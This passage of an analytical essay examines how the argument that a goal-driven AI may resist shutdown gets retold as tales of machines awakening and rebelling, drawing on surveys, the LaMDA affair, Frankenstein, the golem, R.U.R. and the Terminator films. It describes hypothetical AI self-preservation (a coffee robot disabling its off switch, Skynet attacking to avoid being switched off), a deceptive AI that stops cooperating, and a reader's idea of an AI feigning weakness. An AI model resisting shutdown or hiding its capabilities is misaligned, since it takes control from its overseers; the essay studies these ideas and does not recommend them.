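In everyday English, "want" covers both agency and experience. When Bostrom says that an AI wants to calculate digits of pi, he means it is working toward a goal, which respondents associated mostly with agency. A listener who takes "wants" to mean "longs for" is thinking of experience instead, and may reasonably wonder how a computer came to long for anything.

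The loadings show only that respondents attributed more longing to the characters to whom they also attributed more feeling, not that people think wanting requires feeling. The survey's definition of desire also favored this result from the start. Stuart and Kneer's groundwater study even suggests that people don't think wanting requires feeling, since participants were about as ready to attribute a wish to pollute to a company as to a person, and hardly anyone thinks a company has feelings.

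Better support comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about which tasks an AI could do at a human level without subjective experience, meaning feelings or perceptions of its own. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought needed it. So the public ties some abilities to an inner life, more than researchers do. But a judge's work is very different from refusing to be switched off, and a person could think that judging requires feeling while pursuing a goal does not.

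The high loading of rage on experience suggests another way the awakening could enter the story. A machine has to be able to feel before it can hate, so a reteller who has already made the AI hateful has a good reason to make it conscious too. If so, awakenings should be more common in retellings that include hatred than in those that keep the AI indifferent. Blame wouldn't have the same effect. Respondents' judgments of which character deserved more punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, so people can hold a machine responsible without first making it conscious.

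### Why a feeling computer is creepier

A reteller might also add consciousness because it affects audiences. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer. It was either like a normal computer but much more powerful, able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions, or able to plan ahead and act independently. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

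The powerful computer averaged 1.22 and the one that could plan averaged 1.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The one that could feel averaged 3.27. None of the descriptions gave the machine a face, so its looks can't explain the result.

By this measure, the indifferent-goal argument features the least disturbing sort of clever machine. An editor who wants to unsettle readers will do much better by saying that a computer can feel than by saying that it can plan, which hardly disturbs them. The editor could do this without being confused about what wanting requires, or even believing that the computer is conscious. In attraction theory, the wish to unsettle readers would be a motive for passing on a version, and it could operate alongside any mistake about minds.

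The study was small and its participants' average age was 19, so I would give it little weight if the gap were not so large.

 

The descriptions also differed in strength. On the same five-point scale, the feeling computer was rated 3.5 points higher for experience than the ordinary powerful computer, while the planning computer was rated only 2.1 points higher for agency. That imbalance may explain some of the fifteenfold difference in added unease, but probably not all of it. The planning computer also had no goal that threatened anybody, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to a computer that plans to stop them from reaching its off switch.

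Another experiment in the same paper reversed the setup by having participants read about a man who was normal, who couldn't plan, or who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear. They found the man without feelings the most unnerving, rating him 2.88 against 1.88 for the normal man. Gray and Wegner conclude that people are uneasy when something violates their expectations about who can feel. This complicates the case for awakening, because a listener who pictures the AI as a computer should find it creepier if it feels, but one who pictures it as a kind of person, like Omohundro's "human sociopath", should find it creepier if it doesn't.

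### From tool to coworker

The step about disobedience assumes that people struggle with the idea of a machine that acts for itself but isn't anybody. Some evidence for this comes from *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people make sense of AI. It draws on 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

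Anthis and colleagues found three main debates, about how developers build AI, what sort of mind it has, and whether to slow its development. In the debate about mind, people placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker. Other researchers have proposed finer distinctions, such as tools, servants, assistants and mediators, but Anthis and colleagues suggest that people tend to merge them. The scale has no obvious place for Bostrom's AI, which acts independently but is nothing like a colleague. Someone who hears that a machine has stopped behaving like a tool may therefore move it toward the human end of the scale and assume it has feelings.

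Several interviewees reasoned roughly this way. Paul, who had sat on an AI ethics committee, said that AI "can't be an agent of evil when it's just doing as it was told". Sergio insisted that it was "still a tool". Raymond, who thought chatbots might be "an early proto-entity", came close to telling a rebellion story when he mocked the plan to invent something more powerful than people and then enslave it.

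But the coffee robot *is* doing what it was told, so new wants aren't needed to explain its behavior. A reteller needs another cause only after mistakenly describing the robot as disobedient. Even then, waking up is one of several possible causes. The interviewees mostly blamed harmful AI on its data, and some blamed its developers or whoever gave the orders.

There is also evidence that people think about a machine's autonomy separately from its sentience. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes research at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI and other minds. The research treats autonomy and sentience as separate mental models. Agents that work alone may activate the autonomy model, while companions that express emotions may activate the sentience model. If so, a story about an agent pursuing a goal shouldn't by itself make people think of a machine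 that feels.

The awakening story isn't very prominent in the newspaper and Twitter analysis either. Anthis and colleagues used a method that places words close together if people use them in similar ways, and listed the five words nearest to each topic. For existential risk on Twitter, these were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". "Sentience" appeared under a different topic, beside the names of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Five words are a crude summary and can't show what any tweet claimed would cause a catastrophe, but they suggest that people on Twitter discussed AI wiping out humanity largely in terms of what the AI would do.

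The researchers also consider how a warning changes as people repeat it. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may shrink to "superintelligence is coming", which could excite investors. Their example is Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Here people drop the warning's conclusion without adding anything, so a study of how awakening machines enter retellings needs to count additions separately from omissions.

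The study is limited evidence about retelling. Its interviewees were professionals whom the first author recruited through LinkedIn. Nobody asked them to repeat the indifferent-goal argument, and one person coded all the interviews.

The original argument already has a turning point, when a deceptive AI stops cooperating. But it stops because circumstances have changed, and explaining them takes longer than saying "then it woke up." This plausibly helps the awakening story, but it is a conjecture about storytelling. An experiment could separate it from the conjecture about disobedience by giving people two versions of the coffee robot story to retell, one in which the robot follows its order too literally and one in which it abandons the order. If people add an awakening only when the robot disobeys, they are probably looking for a cause for the disobedience. If they add one to both versions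 equally often, the explanation may be drama, or the habit of assuming that anything that can plan can also feel.

### How many people think AI is conscious

If most people already thought AI was conscious, a reteller who mentioned its consciousness would just be describing AI as they saw it. An early result seemed to suggest that most people did think so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more.

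"Some degree" is a low bar. When Dreksler and colleagues asked in May 2024 for the probability that any AI system had subjective experience, the median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. Since at least half the public answered 5% or more, a report could truthfully say that most people saw some chance of it. The medians for 2034 were higher, at 30% for the public and 25% for researchers, and for 2100 they were 60% and 70%.

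The Sentience Institute asks people more directly whether AI is sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that about one in five US adults believed in 2023 that some AI was already sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results for November and December 2024, alongside those from a second sample from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research.

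| Answer | Representative sample (1,099) | Prolific sample (1,510) |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI does not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The Prolific participants had much more experience with AI and were less likely to think it was sentient. This seems to contradict Colombatto and Fleming's finding, but the samples also differed in education, politics and religion. When Pauketat and colleagues broke down the gap in how much mind the samples attributed to AI, they found that people who read and watched more about AI tended to attribute more mind to it. The Prolific sample scored lower despite its greater exposure. The survey's measure of exposure includes films and stories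 as well as news, so it can't show whether using a chatbot has the same effect as watching *Ex Machina*.

A "yes" in these surveys is also hard to interpret. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes genuine beliefs from verbal endorsements, and some respondents may be agreeing with a phrase they have heard. Some will have heard it from a chatbot. Chatbots claimed to be sentient in nearly all the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). These surveys also predate the Hugging Face attack by more than a year. The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025, but Pauketat's summary doesn't include its answers on whether sentient AI exists.

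In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. A common view seems to be that AI probably isn't conscious yet, may become so, and would then be more dangerous. That view fits well with a story in which the trouble starts when the machine wakes up. It fits equally well with the belief that an unconscious AI is already dangerous and a conscious one would be worse, which doesn't contradict the indifferent-goal argument.

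### The LaMDA affair

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Dreksler and colleagues write that some commentators called the claim premature, while others criticized it as a distraction from more pressing AI risks. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that scientists and philosophers generally disagreed with Lemoine.

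Lemoine's claim was about what LaMDA was. He did not say that it planned to harm anyone or resented its makers. On the coding table, his claim would fall entirely under inner life, with motive and relation to the makers left blank. It would be unfair to count it as a distortion of Bostrom, because Lemoine was not retelling the indifferent-goal argument.

The affair shows how easily an account of a machine's inner life can shift. The Sentience Institute describes Lemoine as speculating that LaMDA was self-aware, while Dreksler and colleagues write that he claimed it "had developed subjective experience". Speculating is weaker than claiming, and self-awareness need not involve experience. "Developed" also implies that LaMDA once lacked experience and later gained it, as in a story of awakening. Both descriptions come from researchers who study this subject and have no need to sensationalize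 it.

In the conversations Lemoine published, LaMDA produced statements about a fear of being switched off. Russell's robot avoids being switched off only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off, but a reader could easily take the two for the same phenomenon. LaMDA's statements could have come from fear, as Lemoine thought, or from training on human writing, in which characters who face death are usually afraid of it. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike text "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They add that knowing the text comes from a computer may not be enough to stop it.

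### An open question the argument can leave open

Someone might object that consciousness is a legitimate topic in a discussion of AI. Whether machines could be conscious is a serious scientific question. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive. But the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought conscious machines more likely than not by 2100, so it is reasonable to wonder about future systems.

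Even if all of that is true, the awakening story is still an inaccurate retelling, because the indifferent-goal argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Suppose a very capable AI has a 10% chance (an invented number) of causing a catastrophe by pursuing its goal. In the original argument, the chance is 10% whether or not the AI is conscious. In an awakening story, only a conscious AI is dangerous, so the 10% must be multiplied by the chance that the AI is conscious. The public's median estimate of 30% for 2034 would lower the risk to 3%, and the 5% the public gave for 2024 would lower it to 0.5%. People who have heard only the awakening story can therefore dismiss the danger by doubting that machines will ever feel, much as Pinker dismissed it by doubting that they would crave power.

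Consciousness could still affect the risk indirectly, through the people who can switch the machine off. In the 2007 surveys, respondents' reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its experience and only 0.26 with its agency. Kurt Gray told the Harvard Gazette that people feel worse about ending life support for a patient in a vegetative state if they believe he can still feel. An operator who believed a dangerous system could suffer might likewise hesitate to switch it off, even if it felt nothing.

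## How Frankenstein and The Terminator supply the plot

People who retell the indifferent-goal argument can borrow a reason for the machine to wake up or hate its makers from two centuries of novels, plays and films. Someone who remembers only half of the argument can finish it with a plot they already know. Some version of this explanation must be right, since nobody would mention Skynet if *The Terminator* didn't exist. It is harder to show that fiction changes what people believe about AI, or that the plots don't come from the same habits of mind that shape the retellings.

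### Filling the gaps

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the process in *Remembering* (1932). He had people in Cambridge read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it out from memory, some of them several times over a period of months. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the ghosts, whose part in the story puzzled English readers, often disappeared. Bartlett concluded that people remember a few details and rebuild the rest to make sense to them, using a schema, which is an organized body of past experience of similar things.

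Sperber's student corrects a single word that the lecturer misspelled. A plot schema lets people do the same with a whole story, because it supplies a likely answer to each question the story raises.

| Question | Answer in the indifferent-goal argument | Answer in a familiar plot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did people build it? | To carry out a task | To serve them |
| What changes before it attacks? | Its circumstances, if anything | It wakes up, or has had enough |
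| Why does it attack? | People are in the way or could stop it | Hatred, revenge or fear |

A listener might remember that a robot built to fetch coffee disabled its off switch and injured its owner, but forget why. A servant attacking its master is enough to bring the familiar plot to mind, and the listener then fills the gaps with the answers in the right-hand column, perhaps without noticing.

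If the changes come from a single plot, they should appear together. In an invented example, hatred, awakening and rebellion each appear in 20% of retellings. If retellers add each one independently, all three should appear together in only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of retellings. If retellers always take all three from one plot, the figure should be 20%. A real study would probably find something in between, and even a high figure wouldn't be conclusive, because a reteller who makes the robot hateful already has a reason to make it conscious. A detail with no other likely source would be better evidence. For example, someone who adds a nuclear launch to the coffee robot story has almost certainly been thinking of a film.

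### How Frankenstein's creature lost his voice

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* is the Royal Society's 2018 report on four workshops with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for stories in which unnatural creations rise up against us. The novel fits that description less well than its reputation suggests. Victor Frankenstein never asks his creature to serve him, and he runs away on the night it comes to life. The creature teaches himself to speak and read by secretly watching a family. He turns to murder only after people have repeatedly driven him off, and he tells Victor that "misery made me a fiend."

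The creature hates his maker, which matches the evil-machine story, but consciousness doesn't make him dangerous, since he is conscious and kind for a good part of the book. He resents Victor for abandoning him, whereas the robots and computers of later rebellion stories resent having to work.

The first successful stage version, Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein* (1823), made the creature mute within five years of the novel's publication. He could still win an audience's pity through gesture, but he could no longer argue his case. James Whale's 1931 film added a physical cause for his violence. Frankenstein's assistant drops the healthy brain he has come to steal and instead takes one that a lecturer has just described as a criminal's.

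Even so, the creature in Whale's film is not simply wicked. He kills the assistant, who has been tormenting him with a torch, and he drowns a little girl because he expects her to float like the flowers they have been throwing into a lake. The film allows two explanations for his violence, a bad brain and bad treatment, and the bad brain is much easier to remember and repeat.

Both changes save time. Shelley needs several chapters to show how a gentle creature becomes a murderer, while a film can suggest a cause with one label on a jar. In attraction theory, the length of a play or film is an ecological factor, which would push writers towards a short explanation whatever they thought about monsters.

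The changes are also evidence against the idea that retelling always alters stories about dangerous creations in the same way. Retellings made Frankenstein's creature more innately bad, but they also gave him less of an inner life by cutting the speeches in which he described it. People who retell the AI argument, by contrast, are said to add an inner life that the original lacks.

### How the golem became dangerous

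The golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend, did not originally go on a rampage. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man doesn't answer him, Rabbi Zeira realizes that he isn't human and tells him to return to dust.

The golem becomes dangerous in later tales about rabbis in Poland, which were circulating in print by the seventeenth century. Jacob Grimm published a short version in 1808. A man makes a golem from clay and uses it as a servant, but it grows every day, until he can't reach its forehead to rub out the letter that keeps it alive. He tells it to take off his boots, and when it bends down he erases the letter. The golem is obeying his order when it collapses on him, so he is killed by the weight of the clay rather than by an attack.

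The golem's rampage appears mainly in versions of the legend from the nineteenth century, when writers attached it to Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague. In a version from the 1840s, Loew forgets to remove the magical name from the golem's mouth before the Sabbath, and the golem tears through the Jewish quarter until he takes the name out. This golem is violent, but it isn't described as hating anyone or being tired of working. Paul Wegener's silent film *The Golem* (1920) went further, with a warning in an old book that a demon will reclaim the golem, which will then turn on its master.

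The golem story therefore moved closer to stories of evil machines and rebellion in several steps, most of them long before there was an argument about AI to distort. The Prague tale also shows that retellers may use only part of a plot. It has a powerful servant with little or no mind and an owner who forgets to deactivate it, which is closer to Bostrom's AI than to *Frankenstein*. AISafety.info groups some traditional golem tales with fables about being careful what you wish for.

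### R.U.R. and the first robot revolt

*Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) names Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) as the first science fiction story of a machine uprising. Čapek published the play in 1920, and it introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labor. His robots are artificial people who feel very little. A factory makes them from a synthetic living substance and sells them as cheap workers.

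Helena comes to the factory hoping to free the robots. She persuades its physiologist, Dr. Gall, to make some of them more human, because she thinks they won't hate people if they can understand them. One of the altered robots, Radius, says that he wants no master and wants to be master over others. When Helena explains why she asked for the change, the factory's director replies that nobody can hate people as much as people do. The robots then kill everyone except a builder who, like them, works with his hands.

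All three of the changes discussed here appear in the play. The robots acquire something like an inner life, resent their position, and turn on humanity. But Čapek also lets other characters doubt that the awakening was decisive. The company's commercial director points out that Gall altered only a few hundred robots among millions, and he blames the number that the factory sold.

Čapek also had a reason for giving his robots a grievance. Goode notes that the play dealt with the industrial politics of its time, including the oppression of workers. Human workers have feelings and resent exploitation, so robots that represent them must too. A reteller who borrows the plot to explain Bostrom's AI keeps the resentment, even though that AI doesn't represent workers.

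### What Skynet wanted

James Cameron's two *Terminator* films give different explanations for Skynet's attack. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future explains that people had trusted the new defense computers to run everything. Skynet "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. He doesn't mention consciousness, hatred or resentment.

In the 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, a Terminator reprogrammed by the human resistance gives a longer account. Skynet takes over strategic defense, learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

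| Story | Motive for the harm | Inner life | Relation to the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein*, 1818 | Revenge, so evil-machine | Conscious and kind before the violence | Resents desertion, but was never a servant |
| *Frankenstein*, 1931 | Unclear: a criminal's brain, provocation and a mistake | Has feelings, barely any speech | Fights back against ill-treatment |
| Prague golem, 1840s | None stated | None stated | A servant with no grievance |
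| *R.U.R.*, 1920 | Wish to rule, so evil-machine | Awakening, though a character doubts that it matters | Rebellion |
| *The Terminator*, 1984 | To remove a threat, as in the argument | Silent | The makers are a threat |
| *Terminator 2*, 1991 | To avoid being switched off, as in the argument | "Self-aware", so awakening or unclear | The makers are a threat |

These codes show what someone retelling an AI risk argument could borrow from each story. They don't measure the stories' accuracy, because none of these writers was trying to explain Bostrom's arguments.

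Critics sometimes make the stories sound more alike than they are. Goode writes that *R.U.R.*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* all feature a machine that gains consciousness and self-awareness and rebels against its creators. That describes *R.U.R.* well but fits the 1984 *Terminator* less closely, since the film's only explanation of the attack includes neither consciousness nor a grievance. A scholar summarizing four long works has to compress them, which here produces the familiar plot.

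The table gives some support to the objection that Skynet was always a decent illustration of AI risk arguments. The strongest evidence is that Skynet attacks in the sequel because people are about to switch it off, and Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch for much the same reason. Even Skynet's attack on Russia is a means to an end, since it has no quarrel with the Russians.

The first of two remaining differences is the word "self-aware", which comes just before the panic in the sequel. It might mean only self-knowledge, but a viewer can easily take it to mean that a tool has just become somebody, and nothing in the film discourages that reading.

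The other, less obvious difference is that the coffee robot stays switched on in order to fetch coffee, while the dialogue explaining Skynet in the two films gives it no goal beyond survival. Its wish to survive therefore looks more like an animal's fear of death than an instrumental goal.

The political writer Matthew Yglesias (2022) fills this gap in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He explains the sequel by saying that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it is dead, and the first film by saying that Skynet had some kind of instruction to eliminate threats. Both are sensible guesses, but the lines he quotes mention no goals and no such instruction. He knew the argument about AI risk and used it to complete the film, which is the reverse of what other people do. Evidently, the process Bartlett described can also make the machine in a story indifferent rather than evil, if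 the reteller has the right schema.

### Whether to mention The Terminator at all

Many people who work on AI risk would like everyone to stop talking about *The Terminator*. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that in the early days every article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". When Yglesias suggested the Terminator comparison to the journalist Kelsey Piper, she reacted very negatively.

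Yglesias thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the *Terminator* films, because a great many people have seen them and hardly anyone will read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admits to having skimmed. He thinks the films are about the right general problem, which is how to avoid building something you can't later switch off. He also likes how they handle the politics. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, but in the third film it turns out that this only delayed Skynet, because rival armies had strong reasons to continue the work.

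His advice applies only if the speaker says at once that the worry is about Skynet, whose attack happens offscreen, and not about androids carrying shotguns. He includes a model conversation in which an AI safety researcher answers "Like the Terminator?" with "Basically!" and then explains the difference. A month earlier, skluug (2022) had made a similar case in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, while admitting to "zero relevant expertise".

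Opponents have a practical objection and a substantive one. The practical one is about credibility. *Followup on Terminator*, from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that potential allies won't spend time on an idea that looks silly, and that many machine learning engineers and policy people are already skeptical. It adds that listeners may conclude the speaker got the worry from a film. Yglesias's own evidence partly supports this. He cites a BBC article that compares *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, a film that made people afraid of sharks, and then includes a Facebook researcher's dismissal of the danger from AI.

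The substantive objection is that the comparison suggests the wrong motive. AISafety.info reports that many people in the field dislike it because Skynet is seen in popular culture as malicious, when it is better described as amoral. If that is true, retelling has distorted the film as it has the argument. Cameron's characters describe a computer removing a threat, but audiences remember one that hates us. Quoting the dialogue would then do little good, because listeners respond to the Skynet they remember. But AISafety.info gives no survey of what people remember, so its account is an informed impression.

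Two readers' comments under Yglesias's article illustrate both possibilities. One reader observed that people wipe out other animals that get in their way without hating them, and expected machines to do the same to us. Another imagined being an AI "bent on destroying humankind" that would pose as a modest chess player until it was strong enough to win. The first reader kept the indifferent motive despite the film, while the second made destruction the goal. Two comments don't show how audiences in general respond, but they are a good reason to doubt that the comparison has one predictable effect.

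An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers would give all participants the same accurate account of an indifferent AI, compare the AI to Skynet for half of them, and ask everyone to retell the account a week later. If Yglesias is right, the comparison should help people remember the account without adding hatred to it. If his opponents are right, hatred and awakenings should appear more often in the Skynet group's retellings.

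### What audiences take from fiction

Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, wondered whether we would fear such machines if James Cameron had never made his films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes him approvingly and answers that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers have understood, and mostly for the worse. The research on this influence is much less clear.

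Fear of losing control is common in stories about AI. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope that AI will give us power over others, for example, is paired with the fear that it will turn against us, which they call "uprising". The Royal Society report describes a separate analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control and its loss were a recurring theme of films about AI.

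Neither result shows that audiences believe what they watch. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports an online survey of 1,078 members of the British public about the eight hopes and fears, weighted to represent the country. Respondents said whether they had heard of each one, and rated on ten-point scales how excited or concerned it made them and how likely they thought it was. The table gives the results for the four fears.

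| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation: people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Nearly a third of the British public expected that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". The researchers' label for this statement used the word "uprising", but the statement that respondents read doesn't mention a revolt. Bostrom would agree with it, and so would an optimist who thinks powerful computers will be kind. A journalist who reported that 30% of Britons expect AI to rise up would be adding a rebellion that respondents weren't asked about.

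Survey respondents also described AI in their own words, as if to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and a few dozen wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Across the survey, only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title includes the term they were defining, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues rightly call this sample too small to support conclusions. People can also absorb an idea from a film without naming the film, and the question didn't cover why AI might be dangerous.

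The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran the best-known experiment. They published it in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* and summarized it on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series on a list of popular science fiction they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that killer robots would already be on their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

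Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter call the effect among these fans strong, though their summary does not give its size. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their objections in their own words.

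A null result from a sample of this size rules out a large effect but not a small one. With two groups of about 500 and opinion evenly divided, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points, so the true difference would have to exceed about six points to stand out clearly. The finding about fans has a different weakness, because the researchers chose who got the reminder but had no control over who had spent years watching science fiction. Fans may oppose the weapons because of the films, or because the sort of person who enjoys such films has already thought about what armed robots might do.

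The experiment also did not examine why people oppose autonomous weapons, which is the question that matters most for retelling. Someone may oppose them because they seem evil, or only because they might shoot the wrong people. Years of watching *Terminator* films could leave a person's view of weapons policy unchanged and still supply the plot when they try to explain Bostrom's arguments to a friend.

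In a later national survey, reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. This does not support the simple idea that frightening films make people afraid of AI. It need not contradict Young and Carpenter, since a fan could support AI in general but oppose arming it. The finding is also a correlation, and perhaps people who like technology watch more films about it.

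*It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments that assigned people to different stories. Dystopian fiction made people readier to justify radical political action but did not reduce their trust in government, though many critics would have expected it to. The experiments did not test beliefs about AI, but they show that fiction can change one attitude without changing a related one. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that people commonly use science fiction as a frame of reference for thinking about AI, and that its influence on laypeople is complex and depends heavily on context.

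### Cause or product?

Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, raised a harder problem for the view that Hollywood is responsible by pointing out that American films and television portray lethal robots in many ways, and that plenty of these robots are not trying to overthrow anyone. She asked why the uprising had become so prominent among such varied portrayals, and suspected that the reason was a general worry about the ethics of machines that kill. In a related post, she argued that campaigners against "killer robots" channel public concern rather than manufacture it, since the label made no difference to poll answers.

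If she is right, the uprising plot is popular because it expresses a fear people already have. Someone who retells an AI risk argument as an uprising and a screenwriter who films one would both be responding to that fear, and the film would not have caused the retelling.

A more ordinary explanation for the choice is that people who hear an argument about human extinction will think of stories about extinction. *WALL-E*, about a lovable robot who collects rubbish, doesn't help them finish that argument, however many people have seen it. Far fewer robot stories are relevant than exist overall, and a large share of the relevant ones are about uprisings.

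The histories of Frankenstein's creature and the golem partly support Carpenter. Both became more dangerous in retelling without the influence of *The Terminator*, so something besides modern films must favor dangerous creations. The cause could be psychology or, equally, the demands of the stage and screen. The Royal Society report notes that film and television need bodies, and that storytelling in general prefers human actors in human dramas. Hatred, fear and longing are much easier to act than an optimization process that has no feelings about anybody, and even a screenwriter who understood Bostrom perfectly would still have to write roles that actors could play.

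Older stories also show that artificial beings don't have to rebel. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant from Greek myth, as supposedly the first killer robot, but he was doing his job when he patrolled Crete and threw boulders at invaders. The Royal Society report mentions medieval tales of a bronze head that could answer any question. They end in mishaps and the head's destruction, sometimes when a frightened layperson attacks it. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a young man falls in love with an automaton and goes mad when he finds out what she is, though she has done nothing to him.

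Fiction is probably both a product of existing fears and a cause of how AI risk arguments are retold. Screenwriters favor plots that draw on those fears and work as drama, and people who later retell the arguments borrow details from the films, such as "Skynet" and "self-aware". Those details have no other plausible source, but the general outline has so many sources that no single film is essential. If Cameron had never made *The Terminator*, retellers would still have had a murderous computer in HAL from *2001* and a revolt in *R.U.R.* So even if fiction as a whole matters a great deal, the answer to Scharre's question could be that we would fear autonomous weapons about as much without *The Terminator*.

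### What other countries' robots can show

Comparing places with different fiction could help separate the effects of fiction from those of psychology, but most of the evidence above is from Britain and the United States, and the Royal Society's account covers only the English-speaking West. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's stories about AI are specific to a culture and probably owe most to mid-twentieth-century English-language science fiction. She contrasts Genesis, in which a single God rules over creation, with Daoist accounts of life emerging from the interplay of yin and yang, and with Aboriginal songlines, in which ancestral spirits sing the world into existence.

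These contrasts make it plausible that the idea of a servant turning on its master is specific to certain cultures. But they are contrasts between accounts of how the world began, so they don't show how a listener brought up on Daoist stories would retell the coffee robot example. To find out, someone would have to tell such listeners the example and ask them to retell it.

Japan is the usual example of a country whose fictional robots are friendlier. The most famous is Astro Boy, a robot child with feelings who protects people, whom the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka introduced in the early 1950s. Commentators often connect such characters with Shinto, in which spirits may inhabit natural things and objects. If that connection is real, it should affect the three stories differently. Japanese retellers might readily give a machine an inner life but be less inclined to see this as the moment when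 it becomes dangerous.

However, Japanese audiences have also had the robot rebellion plot for about a century. A Tokyo theater staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, decades before Astro Boy, and Tezuka's own *Metropolis* (1949) has an artificial being who leads a robot revolt. Japanese audiences have since watched *The Terminator* too. Japan therefore has another kind of robot story in addition to the Western kind, so it cannot serve as an example of a country without the Western kind.

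Suppose researchers had Japanese and American participants retell the same account of an indifferent AI, and the Americans added rebellion twice as often. Fiction could explain the difference, but so could religion, experience with industrial robots or the tone of the news. Piper and Pearman's study found large regional differences in the news. Equal rates would be no easier to interpret, since both groups have seen the same films.

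Comparing people within each country would help more. If Americans who have never seen a film about a robot uprising add an uprising to their retellings about as often as Americans who have seen dozens, and the same is true in Japan, then watching such films doesn't explain the addition. If people who have seen more of these films add uprisings more often in both countries, fiction is a more likely cause. The researchers would still have to assign films to some participants, because people who expect revolts may seek out films about them.

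## Which versions are remembered and passed on

Films such as *The Terminator* give people a plot to borrow, but people forget most of the stories they hear and never repeat many of those they remember. Psychologists have found content biases, which are tendencies to remember some kinds of content better or pass them on more often. If these biases favor hatred, danger or machines with feelings, stories about machines that are evil, awaken or rebel could outlast the indifferent-goal argument, even among people who had heard them all equally often.

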